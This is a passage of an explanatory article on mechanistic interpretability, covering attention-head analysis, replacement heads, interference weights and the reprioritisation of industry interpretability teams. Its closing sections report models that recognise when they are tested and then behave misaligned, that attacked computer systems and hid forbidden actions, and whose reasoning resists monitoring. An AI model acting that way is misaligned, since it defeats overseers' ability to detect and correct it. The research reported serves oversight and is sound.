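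The method also revealed a mechanism that Haiku uses to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Certain heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and other heads did so when they clashed. The researchers had expected the model to first work out the color of a banana and then compare it with "yellow". Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23.

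These are real explanations of why heads attend where they do, but they cover only the attention scores. The final pattern also depends on how positions compete in the softmax, and researchers still have to look for that competition by hand. Reconstruction errors can also hide earlier steps. In a question about the end of World War II, the key-side features marked the correct answer, but error nodes obscured how the model had identified it.

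An explanation of one example may not give a general rule. Luger and colleagues used feature pairs to study how Haiku's three-job head handles years. The pairs matched a "1" with the three digits after it, which suggested that the head would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried different years, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

The same team reexamined a head that had selected answers in multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, the head seemed to find and copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant. The team tentatively concluded that the head has one broad job, which may be impossible to reduce to a few dimensions. If so, even after finding the right unit, researchers would have little experience interpreting that kind of object.

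### Building new heads or retraining the model

Researchers outside Anthropic have had more success with replacement layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. In the small language model Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active per token. Each new head reads one direction and writes one direction. An automated test made 24 comparisons of how interpretable Lorsa heads and autoencoder features were. Lorsa heads scored higher in 6, lower in 3, and about the same in 15.

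Some of the new heads are very specific. When Llama 3.1 8B calculates 36+62, three Lorsa heads together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

Lorsa achieves this by leaving the QK circuits complicated. In Pythia, each group of 64 heads shares one QK circuit. Performance dropped sharply when He and colleagues gave these circuits fewer dimensions than the originals, which fits the suspicion that one-dimensional query and key features are too simple. Luger and colleagues add that one-dimensional outputs can split a single behavior, such as copying, into many features.

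The results on superposition are also ambiguous. In the paper's detailed analysis, about half of Pythia's Lorsa heads drew on two or more original heads, but the main text gives the share as about a quarter. One Lorsa head, which performed induction only for the word "you", drew almost equally on two original heads. But both were induction heads, so they may have shared the same task. The OpenMOSS team behind Lorsa has since added Lorsa heads to attribution graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes.

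Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to every connection between two tokens in every head. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss close to its original level. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44%.

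This made attention much easier to trace. On a task that involved copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Draye and colleagues also trained CLTs on both versions and examined the links between features in ten attribution graphs. Accounting for 90% of a link took, on average, 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (single connections between two tokens in one head) and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse version. They did not run this test on OLMo-7B because training CLTs for it would have cost too much.

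Fewer connections do not guarantee that each remaining head performs only one function. The simpler circuits also belong to the retrained model, and a similar loss does not show that the original model worked the same way. Sparse training is therefore most useful to developers willing to deploy the sparse model. Researchers still need something like Lorsa or feature pairs to understand a model already in use.

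## Can circuits be read from the weights, and do they add up to a picture of the whole model?

Even if researchers had found every feature in a model and could explain where each attention head attends, they would still need to know which connections between features are useful. Virtual weights seem the natural place to look because they are the same for every input, but superposition fills them with interference.

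### Interference in the pentagon network

The pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions, is small enough to check by hand. If we number the features in order around the pentagon, its virtual weights are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **1** | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| **2** | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| **3** | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
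| **4** | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| **5** | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

The five 1s are the true weights, and the other twenty are interference.

When feature 1 has a value of 1 and the others are inactive, the five features receive 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. After a bias of −0.31 and the ReLU, the output is 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. This removes all the interference, but feature 1 comes out 0.31 too low. If its value had been below 0.31, its output would also have been zero.

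Two active features can cause worse errors. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, each receives 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so both come out at 0. Feature 2 is inactive but receives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31, so it comes out at 0.31. Such errors are rare when features are sparse, but someone reading the table might conclude that the network uses feature 1 to suppress feature 3.

### Two definitions

Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. In the first, interference is the difference between a weight's actual value and its ideal value, the one it would have if the network's features did not have to share dimensions. In the second, a virtual weight counts as interference if removing it does not raise the loss, which means the weight was useless or harmful.

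The two definitions can give different results. Under the first, the whole weight of 0.31 from feature 1 to feature 2 counts as interference. But when both features are active, this weight cancels the bias and feature 2 comes out at exactly 1. The same weight does harm when features 1 and 3 are active, so under the second definition, whether it counts as interference depends on how often each case occurs.

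Discarding small weights does not work in general, though it would be much easier than either test. Real connections vary in strength, and a weak one can be smaller than the interference from an accidental overlap between two directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters) had real and interference weights of similar sizes. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in sizes in a toy network that stored 128 features in 16 dimensions and had to compute more complicated connections than simple copying.

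Training a second model can also help distinguish real weights from interference weights. When Olah and colleagues trained simple toy networks from two random starting points, only the real weights matched. Applying this test or either definition to a large language model would take a lot of compute. A dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion possible pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore tried estimates that need less compute, such as a weight's average effect on its target. These were more promising for finding the most important weights than for finding every real one.

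It is also unclear whether researchers should ignore interference weights once they have found them. These weights affect the model's behavior, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore these weights, but are not fully convinced.

### How attribution graphs avoid the problem

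Attribution graphs avoid most interference weights by explaining one prompt at a time. With fixed attention patterns, the influence of feature s on feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of the first feature and w_{s→t} is the virtual weight between them, including any route through the fixed attention patterns. Researchers then prune the graph, keeping the features and links that contribute most to the output.

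A connection can appear in a graph only if both of its features are active. A tiny fraction of a CLT's features are active on any token, so almost all virtual weights are left out of the graph. In the pentagon network, a graph for an input with one active feature would contain one connection instead of 25. Some interference can remain when two active features overlap, but that interference did influence the model on that prompt.

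The disadvantage is that a graph explains the model's behavior on only one prompt. It does not show what the same features do on other prompts, or which connections unused on this prompt would matter there. To learn how a model behaves in general, researchers have to study the weights.

### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, small enough to test single weights in detail. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total. These weights cannot vary independently because they are all products of the same much smaller matrices.

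For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the correct token after "IN" is "E". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight can therefore only make predictions worse, though it does little damage because other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely.

Both ends of the connection in this example are tokens, so no learned dictionary is involved and a poor transcoder cannot have caused the problem. The problem would remain even if neurons were already interpretable, because 4,096 tokens have to share the 256 dimensions of the residual stream.

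Turner and colleagues measured two properties of the weights. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove a weight, as in the second definition above. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's output, whether good or bad. They estimate it as

½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the list of the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and Var_p is the variance of those contributions, with each token counted in proportion to its probability p, so contributions to very unlikely tokens count for very little. E is the average over the text. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, both of which make sense after "IN".

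Large weights were sometimes helpful. For a feature that responded to Chinese text, the largest ones favored pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic-script weights down the list but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

In another case, the largest positive weights into a feature for line breaks in code came from token positions, but a second path through attention canceled almost all of their effect. The useful signal came from attention to the surrounding code, and negative direct weights kept the feature from responding strongly to other whitespace.

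Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. The loss was about 3.33 nats at the end of training. Removing the least effective 70% of weights increased it by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1 nats.

Even after the 85% cut, about 50 million weights remained, too many for people to read. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model had parameters, performance fell sharply. They doubt that a better way of ranking weights would help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of these effects were small or uncertain. They estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights.

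Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. Suppose the model has learned that a token ending one word is usually followed by a token starting another. Expressing this rule with individual tokens requires a huge number of useful weights. With units for "end of word" and "start of word", it might need only one. If they are right, reading the weights requires better units as well as removing interference. The tests of effectiveness and helpfulness could help researchers recognize such units, but they take too many resources to apply throughout a frontier model.

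### Training with sparse weights

Developers could instead prevent most connections from forming. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers whose weights were mostly zero, then pruned them to isolate the circuit for each task. Models with more zero weights were easier to interpret but less capable. Increasing model size improved this tradeoff. Other researchers have applied the idea to CLTs by limiting each feature to a few connections from earlier features.

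When Drori repeated the experiment with sparse transformers, he found small, interpretable circuits, but they could be unfaithful to the model's computation. A search for the fewest weights that still give good answers may find a computation that the full model does not use. Researchers therefore need to test the circuit against the full model, as they do with attribution graphs.

### Zooming out

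Removing every interference weight would still leave far too many connections for a person to read. One response is automated interpretability, in which AI systems explain features and circuits. Olah preferred to look for larger-scale structure and universality rather than rely on automation alone.

Automation reduces the work needed for each explanation, but nobody could read a billion of them, even if they were all correct. Another AI system could summarize them, but people would then have to trust it to pick out what matters. Larger-scale structure would reduce the number of things to explain. Universality, the tendency of different networks to learn the same features and circuits, would let researchers reuse findings across models.

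The evidence for universality is mixed. The real weights of simple toy networks matched across training runs, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most features in large transcoders did not recur when they analyzed the same model twice. Until dictionaries give stable results, it will be hard to tell from them whether two models share a feature. Cammarata, who works with neurons directly, reports mostly understanding a whole retrained image model, but has not done this for a large language model.

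Researchers have found some larger units within attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues manually grouped features with similar roles. When their 18-layer model completed an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", they combined several features for the word "Digital" into one node. This made the graph small enough to follow, but the grouping depended on their judgment. Automatic grouping saves labor but needs a rule for which features belong together, and features that respond to similar text may have different effects. Either way, the groups simplify an explanation of the model's response to one prompt and do not show how the whole model is organized.

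Researchers can also describe a model's internal state without first splitting it into features. In a 2026 paper on the internal workspace of language models, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. The lens averages Jacobians from many token positions into one linear map per layer, then uses that map to translate activations into tokens.

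Some positions contribute noise to this average. In October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and fits a separate map to each group. It then combines the maps, mostly discarding groups that give poor results. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

Natural language autoencoders produce longer descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction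 and does not directly reward truthful explanations, so they checked their findings with other methods.

These tools describe a model at a higher level than individual features, but they do not follow the path Olah laid out. They can show that a model represents a concept without identifying the circuit that computed it.

### Changes of priority

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to try to reverse engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025, it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had turned to more immediate problems in making advanced AI safe.

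One reason was the team's disappointment with its own progress and that of others. It listed superposition, especially across layers, among the remaining obstacles. Dictionary learning still made large approximation errors, which showed no sign of going away. Models can also compensate when researchers disable one part, which makes experiments harder to interpret. The team saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough at the frontier.

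Models have also changed and now work through long chains of reasoning, use tools, and interact with complex environments. Most interpretability methods work poorly on such behavior. But these models also show behavior that earlier ones did not, such as recognizing when they are being tested, so researchers can study some safety problems directly.

The team also regretted how it had measured progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, comparing them by reconstruction error and sparsity, but it could not tell from a lower error what people could do with the result. It learned more from tests on practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were still useful for discovering things researchers had not thought to look for.

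Google DeepMind gives an example of the work it now favors. Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, misaligned behavior appeared about 8% of the time. They found the direction by comparing one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

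This argument is about where additional researchers can do the most good. It does not show that reverse engineering is impossible. The team still regards reverse engineering as one bet among several, but thinks researchers should judge it, too, by its results on practical tasks.

Anthropic made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the interpretability team had shifted over the past year from a long-term effort to fully understand models' mechanisms toward work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has also begun to study models at other levels of abstraction.

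Much of the argument concerns current models. They have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behavior. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both developments make the need for tools that examine activations more urgent.

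Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defense.
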